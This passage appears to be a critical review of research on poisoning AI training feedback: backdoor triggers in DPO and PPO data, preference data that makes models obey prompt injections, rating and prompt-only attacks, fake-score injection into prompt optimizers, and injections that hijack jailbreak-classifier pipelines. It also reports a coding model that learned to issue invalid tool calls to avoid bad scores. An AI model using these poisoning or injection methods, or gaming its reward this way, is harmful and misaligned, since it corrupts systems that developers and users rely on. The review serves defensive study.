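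*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a research programme on backdoors, cites the 0.5 percent result as evidence that DPO is "surprisingly susceptible". But a crowdworker couldn't carry out this version of the attack, because it requires the whole dataset, a model trained on the clean version of it, and permission to edit other people's comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also studies an attacker who flips labels in a fixed dataset and can't add comparisons. A red-teamer, by contrast, can add comparisons but can't change existing ones.

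An outsider might use a public model to select which comparisons to mislabel, hoping that the selection also works against the developer's model. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how much the most influential comparisons overlapped between their models. In the top 0.5 percent, Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer is training would therefore probably lose most of the benefit of selecting comparisons.

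Rando and Tramèr had found that selecting the poisoned data in a similar way did little to strengthen an attack on PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning protect it against poisoned data selected this way, but they didn't test this explanation.

Their experiments without a trigger show how much a trigger helps the attacker. When they swapped labels but left the prompts unchanged, they had to poison about 25 percent of the data even when they chose the examples carefully, which was roughly as effective as poisoning 50 percent at random. Without a trigger, the false labels conflict with honest labels on similar prompts. The researchers call attacks without a trigger impractical and recommend checking the prompts for tampering.

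### Other models and other goals

Testing an attack on three or four models gives little evidence about models in general. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. In one attack, they poisoned 3 percent of Anthropic's preference data so that, after a trigger, the model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. They used a language model to rewrite the preferred answers to include one of these targets. A red-teamer who can only choose between two answers couldn't do this, so the results apply better to an insider or a dataset publisher.

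Averaged over the four targets, the trigger raised the share of answers mentioning the target by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9B. Model size did not reliably predict the effect. The attack worked much better on the larger Qwen-2.5 models than on the smallest one, but in Llama 2 the increase fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 points at 13 billion. Rando and Tramèr had also found that a larger model was no more resistant, though they compared only two models. A developer can't assume that a threshold measured on one model will hold for another.

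The choice of trigger mattered just as much. With Tesla as the target on Llama-3-8B, the effect ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers. Phrases that were out of place in the conversation tended to work better than ordinary ones, perhaps because unpoisoned prompts rarely contain them, but they are also easier for a reviewer to spot. Rando and Tramèr found little difference between triggers in their reward models, but they tested mostly strange strings.

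Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01 to 5 percent. The logarithm of how often the model mentioned the target rose roughly in a straight line with the rate. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, they fitted

log(frequency) = 143.37 × rate − 7.41

With natural logarithms, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. The formula from Fu and colleagues gives a frequency of about 0.1 percent at 0.5 percent poisoning and about 4.5 percent at 3 percent poisoning, so most of the effect comes at the highest rates. This suggests that, in this case, a minimal amount of poison does not substantially change the model, although Fu and colleagues conclude that it can. The formula is only a rough guide, since for Trump on the same model the fitted version predicts a frequency above 100 percent at 3 percent poisoning.

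A second attack made answers worse after a trigger. Fu and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of another dataset, which rates answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. To damage one of these traits, they labeled the answer that was worse on it as the preferred one. Helpfulness and instruction-following fell sharply in most models, while honesty and truthfulness fell much less.

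They also tested whether a backdoor can respond to triggers absent from the training data. They added the current year to every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean examples and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2020 to 2023, and between 27 and 32 on prompts dated 2024 to 2027, so it had learned something like "from 2024 onwards" as the trigger. *GREAT* (2025) pursues the same goal with triggers based on emotional language instead of a fixed word. Such attacks weaken the word-counting defence because the dataset no longer needs to contain one conspicuous string.

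Methods designed for noisy labels didn't help much. Fu and colleagues tried rDPO, a version of DPO that allows for some wrong labels, on Llama-2-7B, and the average damage fell from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Another variant, IPO, reduced it to 22.7, possibly because it overfits less. A loss that allows for random mistakes may not suit an attacker whose wrong labels all favor the same behavior and share a trigger.

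### Making a model easier to hijack

Poisoned preference data can also make a model easier to attack later. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to make models more likely to follow prompt injections. Each poisoned example in their method, PoisonedAlign, combines two unrelated tasks in one prompt and introduces the second as a prompt injection would. The answer marked as preferred carries out the second task and ignores the first. Both tasks can be harmless, so a search for harmful content wouldn't reveal the poisoning.

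Shao and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, added 100 poisoned ones, and trained four open models with DPO for three epochs. They tested every combination of seven user tasks and seven injected tasks, such as summarizing a text or detecting spam. In the main measure, an attack succeeds if the model does the injected task but not the user's.

The effect was largest for Llama-3-8B on the ORCA-DPO dataset. Averaged over the 49 combinations, the success rate of one strong injection attack rose by 0.33, from 0.37 after clean training to 0.70 after poisoned training. On the same data, the rate rose by 0.26 for Gemma-7B, 0.08 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for Falcon-7B. Shao and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B were more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

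The increase of 0.33 partly reflects the strict definition of success. Under a looser definition, which counts an attack as successful whenever the model does the injected task, the rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.56 to 0.71. A little under half of the 0.33 increase therefore came from injections that the model would previously have ignored or failed to carry out. In the remaining cases, the model had already been doing the injected task, and the poisoning made it stop doing the user's task. This may make the attack more noticeable to a user, since the requested answer is missing.

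Poisoned examples built around one style of prompt injection also made Llama-3-8B more vulnerable to four other styles. When Shao and colleagues instead adapted Rando and Tramèr's method, using a single secret word, susceptibility to prompt injection didn't increase.

This generality also has a disadvantage for the attacker. A secret word works partly because honest data doesn't contain it, whereas developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already train their agents on examples of ignoring prompt injections. Those examples would teach the opposite of what the poisoned ones teach. Shao and colleagues poisoned general preference data, so their main results indicate what could happen to a developer that does little training against injections.

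They list three ways an attacker could poison the data: publishing a poisoned dataset, joining a crowdsourcing project, and rating a chatbot's answers. Their experiments most closely match the first, because they composed the prompts and supplied both answers. A chatbot user would have to get the model to obey the injection at least once before approving the result. That wouldn't be hard with some models, since Llama-3-8B already did the injected task more than half the time with clean training.

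### Poison at two stages

These attacks all target preference data, but an attacker might also reach the supervised examples that a developer trains on first. In June 2026 Sanderson and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning both. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The supervised stage used 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refused harmful requests. The researchers poisoned a small share of those refusals by adding an ordinary-sounding phrase to the prompt and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. They then trained each model on Anthropic's harmlessness data with either DPO or PPO, and poisoned some of those comparisons in the usual way, using the same phrase. They tested the model on 250 new harmful requests containing the phrase and counted how often it complied.

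Poisoning 2 percent of the refusals, about 90 examples, was enough to make the model comply more than 90 percent of the time after the supervised stage. Rando and Tramèr got no universal backdoor from supervised training alone, most likely because of the quality of their poison. Sanderson and colleagues wrote full harmful answers and took their test requests from the same collection as the poisoned examples. Rando and Tramèr used only answers that crowdworkers had elicited from Anthropic's models, and many of those answers are barely harmful. In one pair that Sanderson and colleagues reproduce, the prompt asks for help with an attack on a politician and neither answer provides any.

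The next stage of training, either DPO or PPO on unpoisoned comparisons, then seemed to remove the backdoor. Compliance fell to nearly zero in every model. A developer who tested the finished model for this backdoor, even with the right phrase, would conclude that it was gone.

The triggered behavior returned when the second stage was poisoned too, most clearly with PPO. Poisoning only 5 percent of the comparisons or only the supervised examples had almost no effect, but doing both made the larger models comply with many of the triggered requests. This fits the explanation of why PPO is hard to poison, because the poisoned supervised examples make the assistant somewhat likely to write a harmful answer after the phrase, which the corrupted reward model can then reinforce. The attack failed on the smallest model even with 10 percent of the comparisons poisoned.

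With DPO, the second stage was already vulnerable without any help. The researchers reported these results for the smallest model:

| Refusals poisoned | DPO comparisons poisoned | Compliance with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call their general finding the "single-attacker illusion" because each attack looks negligible when tested alone. The name fits the PPO results well but overstates the case for DPO, where 1.5 percent poison at one stage already produced 92.8 percent compliance and splitting the poison helped only a little. Their "fixed budget" also adds percentages of two datasets of very different sizes. The split attack used roughly 450 poisoned examples and the DPO-only attack about 640, so splitting saved more examples than the percentages suggest.

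These results also raise a question about Rando and Tramèr's 5 percent threshold. For simplicity, they had also left the poisoned data in the supervised stage, although they state that the attack works without it. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5 percent of the data at the preference stage alone had almost no effect on PPO. The studies used different models and training settings, which may explain the disagreement. Rando and Tramèr's attack may also have relied more on the poisoned supervised data than they thought.

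The attacker would need to plant the same trigger in both the supervised and preference data, so two unrelated attackers are much less dangerous than one person who can contribute to both datasets. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers working independently with different trigger phrases, the attacks didn't reinforce one another. With DPO, the phrase from the preference stage had a large effect and the phrase from the supervised stage a small one. With PPO, neither phrase had much effect.

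An additional clean training stage can protect a model, but only against poison that entered before it. When the researchers placed a clean DPO stage between the poisoned supervised examples and PPO, the poisoned reward model could no longer bring the backdoor back. But a backdoor they planted during DPO survived into PPO.

Some developers now replace human preferences with automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. Sanderson and colleagues argue that such training is robust to preference poisoning because it has no preference labels to falsify. However, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in this kind of training can still plant a trigger that bypasses a model's safety training.

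### A preference that barely changes the answers

A model can learn false preference labels without the attack succeeding. In October 2026, Wu, Hong and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that models in one experiment learned nearly all the poisoned preferences but seldom acted on them. The paper mainly studies poisoned training data that also raises a model's score on a benchmark, or standard test, which gives developers a reason to use the data. With supervised fine-tuning, these attacks succeeded on at least 82 percent of new inputs containing the trigger, at poisoning rates of 2 to 10 percent.

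They then tried the same idea with DPO on Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, poisoning 10 percent of the comparisons. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the goal was to make the model express a negative view of AI without being asked for one. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer criticized AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without the criticism.

To measure what the models had learned, Wu and colleagues checked which of the two answers each model assigned a higher probability. After training, the share of poisoned pairs in which the critical answer was more probable rose from 6.5 to 98.7 percent for Pythia and from 1.3 to 99.6 percent for Qwen. The change was smaller when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts about AI. The share of negative answers rose from 1 to 30 percent for Pythia and from 1 to 7 percent for Qwen.

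Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's objective is the cause. Its loss depends on the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so training can reverse their order without making the preferred answer likely. Suppose a model gives the critical answer a probability of one in a million and the neutral answer one in 100,000. Training could reverse their order by cutting the neutral answer's probability to one in ten million and leaving the critical answer's unchanged. The model would then nearly always write some third answer that was not in the labeled pair. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, directly raises the probability of the answer the attacker wants.

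Wu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the gap between 7 and 30 percent shows how much the outcome can depend on the model. Still, poisoning 10 percent of the data achieved little here, while Sanderson and colleagues, also using DPO, got 92.8 percent compliance by poisoning 1.5 percent. A fixed phrase is probably easier to learn as a trigger than a broad topic. The goals also differ. A model faced with a harmful request mostly either refuses or complies, so training that makes refusal less likely tends to produce compliance. But a model can write about AI in many ways without criticizing it, so making one neutral answer less likely leaves the others available.

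## Experiments in which an ordinary user can only prompt and rate

A serious objection to the idea that ratings can poison a model is that chatbot users can rate answers but can't write them. If a model never makes a certain false claim, nobody can give that claim a thumbs-up, and approving what the model already says should teach it very little.

*LLM Hypnosis*, a study from MIT, tests this objection. According to Hillel and colleagues, developers have treated user ratings as low-risk partly because other users dilute them and partly because past research suggested that preference training changes a model's tone and caution but not its factual knowledge.

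### Getting the model to say something false

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* writes a prompt that gives the model a true answer and a false one and tells it to choose between them at random. The attacker then upvotes the response if it is the false answer and downvotes it if it is the true one. The model produces every answer, so the attacker only has to prompt and rate, as any ordinary user can.

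Models follow this instruction well enough for the attack. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 47 percent of the time. Zephyr-7B, an older open model, gave it 68 percent of the time, sometimes with extra text around it.

It might seem simpler to order the model to make the false claim every time. The KTO loss shows why that would teach it little. For an answer rated good, the loss is 1 − σ(β(r − z₀)), where r measures how far training has moved the answer's probability. At the start, r and z₀ are both zero, so the loss pushes up the log-probability of every approved answer with the same strength, β/4. How far the model moves depends on how much room it has left. Suppose the prompt allows only two answers, and the model gives the false one with probability p = σ(s), where s is its leaning toward the false answer. Then

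d log p / ds = 1 − p

If the model is already almost certain to give the false answer, 1 − p is close to zero and the approval hardly changes s. If the false answer is very rare, each approval has a large effect, but the attacker seldom gets the chance to give one. Averaged over attempts, the push is

(β/4) · p · (1 − p)

This is greatest at p = 0.5, about five times smaller at p = 0.05 and 25 times smaller at p = 0.99. Disapproving of the true answer when it appears adds the same amount again. The even odds help the attacker. Hillel and colleagues also say that the attack works by choosing prompts for which r is near zero, but that cannot explain it when training starts, because r is then zero for every prompt.

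The calculation counts attempts rather than ratings. An attacker with unlimited patience could keep prompting until a rare answer appeared, and rating that answer would have nearly twice the effect of rating one that had even odds of appearing.

### Two hundred poisoned ratings

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public preference dataset and represented feedback from honest users. A script assembled the poisoned examples from prepared answers and assigned the ratings by rule, so nobody rated a live model. The researchers then asked the trained model about the same subjects without telling it to choose at random.

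In the main test, the model had to pick one of two statements. It picked the false one, which said that an invented animal exists, 5 percent of the time before the attack and 51 percent afterwards. The rate rose to 65 percent when the attacker also ended each attack prompt with the ordinary question about the animal, probably because this tied the false answer to the question other people would ask. For false financial news, such as a market crash that never happened, the rate went from 34 to 81 percent, and it was still 73 percent with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

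In the third attack, the attacker promoted insecure code by approving programs that skipped the check on whether a website's security certificate is valid. After training, the model picked the insecure version 53 percent of the time when it had to choose between two programs. It also skipped the check in 60 percent of the programs it wrote for open-ended requests. This second result is the most worrying in the study, because programmers ask for code this way. However, the printed examples use the same website in training and testing, so the behavior might not extend to code for other sites.

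### Why the false facts rarely appeared in free text

The attacks on factual knowledge mostly failed when the model had to write its own answer. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 ratings, with 10, 30 or 40 percent of them poisoned. When asked an open question about the invented animal or the financial news, the model answered as it would have before the attack. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave a false answer 16 percent of the time.

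A forced-choice test makes the attack look stronger because it measures only which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability to, even if it might hardly ever write either, and leaves out "I don't know" as an answer. A model with no preference would score 50 percent, so the rise from 5 to 51 percent means that the model went from rejecting the false claim to having almost no preference. The published configuration files also list some invented facts for both training and testing, so familiar wording may have raised the scores. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with DPO: their models learned nearly all the poisoned preferences, but their output seldom reflected them.

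As an upper bound, Hillel and colleagues also gave the attacker direct access to the training data, so that the poisoned examples paired the plain question with the false answer. With the same 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model then gave the false answer to 93 percent of open questions. KTO can therefore teach a false fact. An ordinary user has difficulty doing so because the training uses an unusual prompt that asks for a random choice, and most of what the model learns does not carry over to other prompts.

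Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack carried over better because the model could already write both versions, so training only had to change which one it tended to write. Teaching it that an unknown animal exists means overriding what it would otherwise say. If they are right, ratings are more dangerous for a model's habits than for its facts, and an attacker would do best to promote something the model already does occasionally.

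The effects under DPO were small. With 2,000 examples and 10 percent poison, the researchers report false answers to 5 percent of open questions and false choices "in 11% relative to model prior", which could mean a rate of 11 percent or a rise of 11 points. They call this comparable to KTO, but either reading is far below the 51 and 65 percent they got with KTO, so the result supports only the weaker claim that DPO isn't immune. Hillel and colleagues also say in their abstract that a single user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes to model behavior". That fairly describes the code experiment, but for invented facts it holds mainly in multiple-choice tests.

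### Poisoning with prompts alone

An attacker may need only to submit prompts, without rating any answers. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies this attack on a developer that collects users' prompts, has the model answer them during PPO, and scores the answers with an unpoisoned reward model.

The attack exploits the reward model's mistakes. No reward model recognizes every toxic answer, so some prompts produce answers that are toxic but still score well. If the attacker submits many such prompts and they all contain a particular name, PPO rewards the model for being toxic when that name comes up. Other prompts continue to teach it to be polite. PPO can reinforce only what the assistant writes, which was a problem for Rando and Tramèr's attacker. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by choosing prompts that made the toxic answer likely from the start.

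In the search for prompts, GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for the target model, and a public classifier of offensive language stood in for its reward model. One method selected suitable prompts from existing text, and the other constructed prompts that would lead a model to repeat a toxic sentence the classifier had failed to catch.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 4,000 prompts, some of them poisoned, with a politician's name as the trigger. To test it, they had the model respond to toxic comments from Wikipedia, with and without the name, and a separate classifier scored the toxicity of its responses from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.079 without the name and 0.074 with it. The poisoned models scored as follows:

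| Share poisoned | Selected prompts, without name | Selected prompts, with name | Constructed prompts, without name | Constructed prompts, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

Only 40 constructed prompts, 1 percent of the dataset, made the model's responses more than three times as toxic when the name appeared. Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten users could supply 1 percent of a dataset, since InstructGPT's users contributed an average of about 38 prompts each.

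But 200 and 400 constructed prompts each had a much smaller effect than 40. If the poison alone caused the toxicity, more of it should not have had a smaller effect, so chance differences between training runs probably account for part of the result. The poisoned Llama 2 was also compared with the original model, not with one trained on the same data without the poison, so it is hard to tell what effect the training itself had.

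The experiments on smaller models include that comparison, and the results are mixed. Chen and colleagues used three models from the GPT-Neo family, an open imitation of GPT-3. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, had a toxicity score of 0.260 with the name before any of this training. Clean training lowered the score to 0.056, while training on everyday dialogue plus constructed prompts left it at 0.252, so the poison mostly prevented the training from making the model more polite about this politician. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, randomly chosen prompts containing the name raised toxicity to 0.256, more than either attack method did.

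The reward models were small classifiers of hate speech, toxic comments or sentiment. A large reward model trained on human preferences should be harder to fool, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on how easily the reward model is fooled. They also expect models such as ChatGPT to refuse many of the prompts, which would force an attacker to collect many more. As a defense, they suggest checking high-scoring answers with several reward models, because an answer that fools one may not fool the others.

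The attack still matters for how developers protect themselves, because the attacker never submits suspicious ratings and so discarding them would not stop it.

### Corrupting the instructions instead of the weights

Developers can also improve an assistant without retraining it, by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. A language model can do this automatically by reading a batch of users' requests, the assistant's answers and a score for each answer, then writing new instructions meant to raise the scores. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested whether an attacker can corrupt such a prompt optimizer.

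They used GPT-4.1 as both the assistant and the optimizer in most experiments and ran the optimizer for 50 steps. They measured how often the assistant complied with 300 harmful test requests, both before optimization and at the worst point during it:

| What the attacker did | How the system scored answers | Compliance at the start | Highest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent harmful requests | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
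| Sent harmful requests | Correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Added fake scores to harmful requests | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% |
| Added fake scores, with 10% of requests harmful | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% |
| Replaced the real scores with scores for harmfulness | Harmfulness | 7% | 54% |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 | Harmfulness | 1% | 24% |

Harmful requests alone backfired on the attacker, because the optimizer responded to them by adding instructions to refuse, even though its only stated goal was helpfulness. But this result depended heavily on the developer's choice of score. When Zhao and colleagues scored correctness instead of helpfulness, the same requests made the assistant much less safe without any tampering. They think the helpfulness score also partly rewards safe behavior.

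To replace the scores, an attacker must control the scoring system, for instance by breaking into an outside service that supplies them. An ordinary user can't do this but can carry out the fake-score attack, which works because the optimizer reads requests and scores together as text. The attacker writes fake scores into the requests, with high numbers on those likely to produce harmful answers and low numbers on the rest. The optimizer treats these numbers as real feedback and writes instructions that favor compliance. The attacker needs to know roughly which requests will produce harmful answers, and can find out by trying them.

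This attack is prompt injection aimed at the optimizer, and a simple fix removes most of its effect. When Zhao and colleagues marked where each user's request begins and ends, the highest compliance rate fell from 30 to 15 percent, and helpfulness scores did not drop. The reduced rate was still about twice the starting rate of 7 percent.

The result with 10 percent harmful requests is the most realistic but lacks a matching control. It is compared with the run in which every request was harmful, where the optimizer had learned to be more careful. With mostly harmless requests, the optimizer might have added fewer warnings, and compliance might have risen even without fake scores. Zhao and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

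A corrupted system prompt is much easier to find than corrupted weights, because a developer can read it. One of the prompts in this study told the assistant to ignore all internal safety rules. A developer who reviewed each new version would catch that immediately and could restore the previous one. The danger is greatest when the optimizer runs unattended and the developer looks only at the average score.

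### Learning from every reply

Researchers have also looked for ways to learn from users who never rate an answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages. A user who writes "I said yes or no only" has explained what was wrong with the last answer, and the model can usually correct itself after reading this. Their method compares how likely the model finds each token of its original answer with and without the follow-up message:

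A = log( π(token | conversation, follow-up) / π(token | conversation) )

If a complaint cuts the probability of a word from 0.6 to 0.06, A is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely next time. After training on about 14,000 real conversations without ratings, Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark the researchers used, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

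An attacker can convey more with a reply than with a thumbs-down. A user could reject a true statement and supply a false correction. If the model accepted the correction, training would lower the probability of the true words. The user still couldn't insert the false words directly, because the version of the training method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used adjusts only the probabilities of tokens already in the answer. They report that irrelevant replies have little effect on training, but this offers no obvious protection because a false correction would be relevant.

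*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains AI agents while people use them. It learns from users' replies and corrections, tool output, and changes on the screen. Strangers' ratings pose little risk to a personal agent that learns from one person. But if tool output includes web pages or emails, a stranger could write text that becomes part of the training signal without ever using the agent.

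A model can learn to exploit flaws in its training feedback even when no attacker is involved. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded examples in which its coding model had issued an invalid command to a tool. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed the problem by counting such commands as failures. The company also tests each new version on benchmarks before release, which should catch a general decline but would probably miss a change that affects only one library or website.

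Test-time learning is even more direct, because a service trains on the user's own words during the conversation. It adjusts a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, so that the model better predicts the kind of text it is receiving. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user can exploit this to weaken a model's safety training. They sent models 11 increasingly harmful messages on one topic, let the adapter learn from each, and then sent a harmful request. As a control, they sent the same messages and request to models with learning switched off.

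Learning increased the share of successful attacks by 13 percentage points on average across four open models. Llama 3.1 8B went from 15 to 31 percent on a single try. When the attacker could try the final request ten times, the average increase was 22 points. Part of the increase could come from the conversation, since a model that learns may also give worse answers earlier in it. To isolate the adapter's effect, Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the final request with no conversation before it. The model complied at least once in ten tries for 5 percent of requests without the adapter and 35 percent with it.

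Here users do write the training text, because it consists of their own messages. But the service discards the adapter when the session ends, so attackers affect only their own conversations. The adapter also raised compliance with harmful requests on other topics only from 1 to about 2 percent. The same method would threaten other users if a service shared one adapter among many people or merged what the adapter had learned into the next model.

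### What a commercial service would change

These researchers trained the weights of only small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that a strong model would choose at random when told to. Zhao and colleagues changed the behavior of GPT-5.1, but through its instructions and with full control of the scores. The experiments don't show whether larger models would resist false claims better because they know more, or learn them faster because they pick up patterns from fewer examples.

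The training methods differ too. Hillel and colleagues trained the assistant directly on ratings, whereas Meta first trained a reward model on users' heart reactions, and OpenAI combined its signal from thumbs-up clicks with other rewards. In a system like Meta's, the attack would have to affect the reward model and then, through it, the assistant. If the developer used new prompts to train the assistant, the assistant would be unlikely to mention the invented animal.

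Per-account limits would stop some of these attacks but not others. OpenAI's old cap of 200 prompts per user would have let one person supply all 200 poisoned ratings in the code experiment, while the 5,000 ratings behind the 16 percent result would have required at least 25 accounts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists signs of coordinated ratings that a service could watch for, including unusually fast submissions, ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, and a sudden rise in top ratings from one region. A service watching for these signs would catch a careless script more easily than a person who spread 200 ratings over several weeks.

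Developers could also check ratings against the prompts, and discard or downweight those where the answer largely copies the prompt. Hillel and colleagues' attacker writes the false claim into the prompt and has the model repeat it, and Chen and colleagues' constructed prompts work in much the same way. Developers would lose some honest feedback on tasks such as editing and proofreading, where a good answer repeats much of what the user wrote. The filter would be less effective against the code attack, in which the prompt only has to name an insecure option and the model writes the rest.

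A real attacker could also build on each round of retraining, as a dishonest crowdworker could, but Hillel and colleagues' experiment had only one round. If the first round made a false answer slightly more common, the attacker could start getting it in response to ordinary questions and approve it there. The attacker would then no longer need the artificial prompt, which seems to have kept the model from generalizing what it learned.

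## Experiments in which false attack reports retrain a safety classifier

Huang and colleagues found that a person who reports a jailbreak can make a safety classifier block harmless questions or miss harmful ones. This person seems to have even less influence on training than one who rates answers, because they control only the text of the attack, and the developer adds everything made from it to the training set as "unsafe". The attack exploits a step meant to help developers learn more from each report.

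### Learning from a single jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for new jailbreaks and retrain their classifier quickly when one appears, rather than look for a classifier that catches everything. Their reason was that defenses against jailbreaks rarely last, and attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release.

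Because a new attack comes with very few examples, rapid response uses a language model to generate more. The model reads an observed jailbreak, summarizes its strategy, and writes similar jailbreaks that ask for other kinds of harm. The developer labels these variants unsafe, mixes them with an equal number of harmless prompts, and retrains the classifier.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, including fictional framings, requests hidden in code, conversations that escalate gradually and messages in cipher. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 1,000 variants of each kind. The classifier was Llama Guard 2, which screened prompts for three assistants. Retraining after a single example of each kind cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions, such as a cipher not used in training, by a factor of more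 than 15. The system refused only slightly more of the harmless queries in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

Most of this benefit came from the variety of the examples. With 1,000 variants of each kind of jailbreak, about 1.3 percent of attacks succeeded. When Peng and colleagues instead repeated the one observed jailbreak until the dataset was just as large, 12 percent succeeded on average.

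However, the variants were not always attacks. Peng and colleagues report many failures. In one example, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak about bomb-making but instead asked for a device to warn a neighborhood of an emergency. The method they describe has no step for removing such failures, so even without false reports, the pipeline can teach the classifier that some harmless requests are unsafe. They also warn that attackers who know how a rapid response system works might design attacks to exploit it.

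### How a report can hijack the pipeline

Huang and colleagues did this two years later with newer models. They trained Llama Guard 4, a classifier with 12 billion parameters, on 3,000 harmless WildChat queries and 3,000 jailbreak variants. Google's Gemini models wrote the variants from 900 jailbreaks, 300 of each of three kinds. The attacker had written some of those jailbreaks.

The weak point is the model that writes the variants. It has to read each report to imitate it, and language models don't reliably separate text they should study from instructions they should follow. An attacker can therefore put a prompt injection in a report. If the injection works, the model stops writing variants of the jailbreak and instead outputs texts the attacker has chosen, such as ordinary exam questions about law. The pipeline labels these texts unsafe, as it does everything generated from a report.

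Huang and colleagues stress that their attacker can't change any labels. The report is correctly labeled "unsafe" because it is an attack, but the law question that ends up in the training set is harmless, so its label is false. The attacker can use only the "unsafe" label but can attach it to almost any text, which is much closer to an insider's control than the description of the attack suggests.

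Checking that each report is a genuine attack doesn't expose the poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues had a Gemini model judge whether each report was harmful and whether it sought the same thing as the original jailbreak. Poisoned reports passed the first test 97 percent of the time and ordinary ones 90 percent, while both groups passed the second about 88 or 89 percent of the time. The model only read the reports and didn't try them on an assistant, so these results don't establish that the altered jailbreaks still worked. A separate check for prompt injections caught about 90 percent of the poisoned reports.

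The prompt injection causes most of the damage. Huang and colleagues also poisoned reports without one, for instance by working a product's name into the jailbreak. The classifier then blocked only 6 to 9.5 percent of harmless questions about the product, compared with at least 95 percent when the reports contained the injection.

### What 1 percent means

Most of the published results are for a poisoning rate of 1 percent. The pipeline made 1,000 variants from each set of 300 reports, so it used every report three or four times, or 3.33 times on average. To fill 1 percent of the 6,000 training examples, the attacker needed

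0.01 × 6,000 / 3.33 = 18 reports

These 18 reports produced between 54 and 72 training examples, and the number of poisoned ones was lower whenever the injection failed. The share looks different depending on what one divides by:

| Compared with | Total | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 6,000 | 1% (about 60 examples) |
| Unsafe training examples | 3,000 | 2% (about 60 examples) |
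| All reports | 900 | 2% (18 reports) |
| Reports of the same kind of jailbreak | 300 | 6% (18 reports) |

The attacker therefore has to write one report in 50. The rate looks like one in 100 because the developer adds harmless queries that nobody reported.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the multiplication they call an "attack amplifier" left the attacker's share unchanged because it multiplied honest reports by the same factor. The attacker had 2 percent of the reports and ended up with 2 percent of the unsafe examples. The multiplication did raise the number of poisoned examples from 18 to about 60, and it gave the attacker a model to hijack.

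They claim at the end of their paper that a single input expands into "hundreds of poisoned training examples", but the number given in their appendix is three or four. The larger figure would be realistic in the setting Peng and colleagues studied, where the developer has seen only one example of a new attack and makes 1,000 variants from it. If a saboteur supplied that example, the variants could make up about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training examples, or 8 percent. Making many variants of a report is therefore most dangerous when an attack is new and few other people have reported it, which is also when rapid response is most useful.

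### Why the classifier blocks harmless questions

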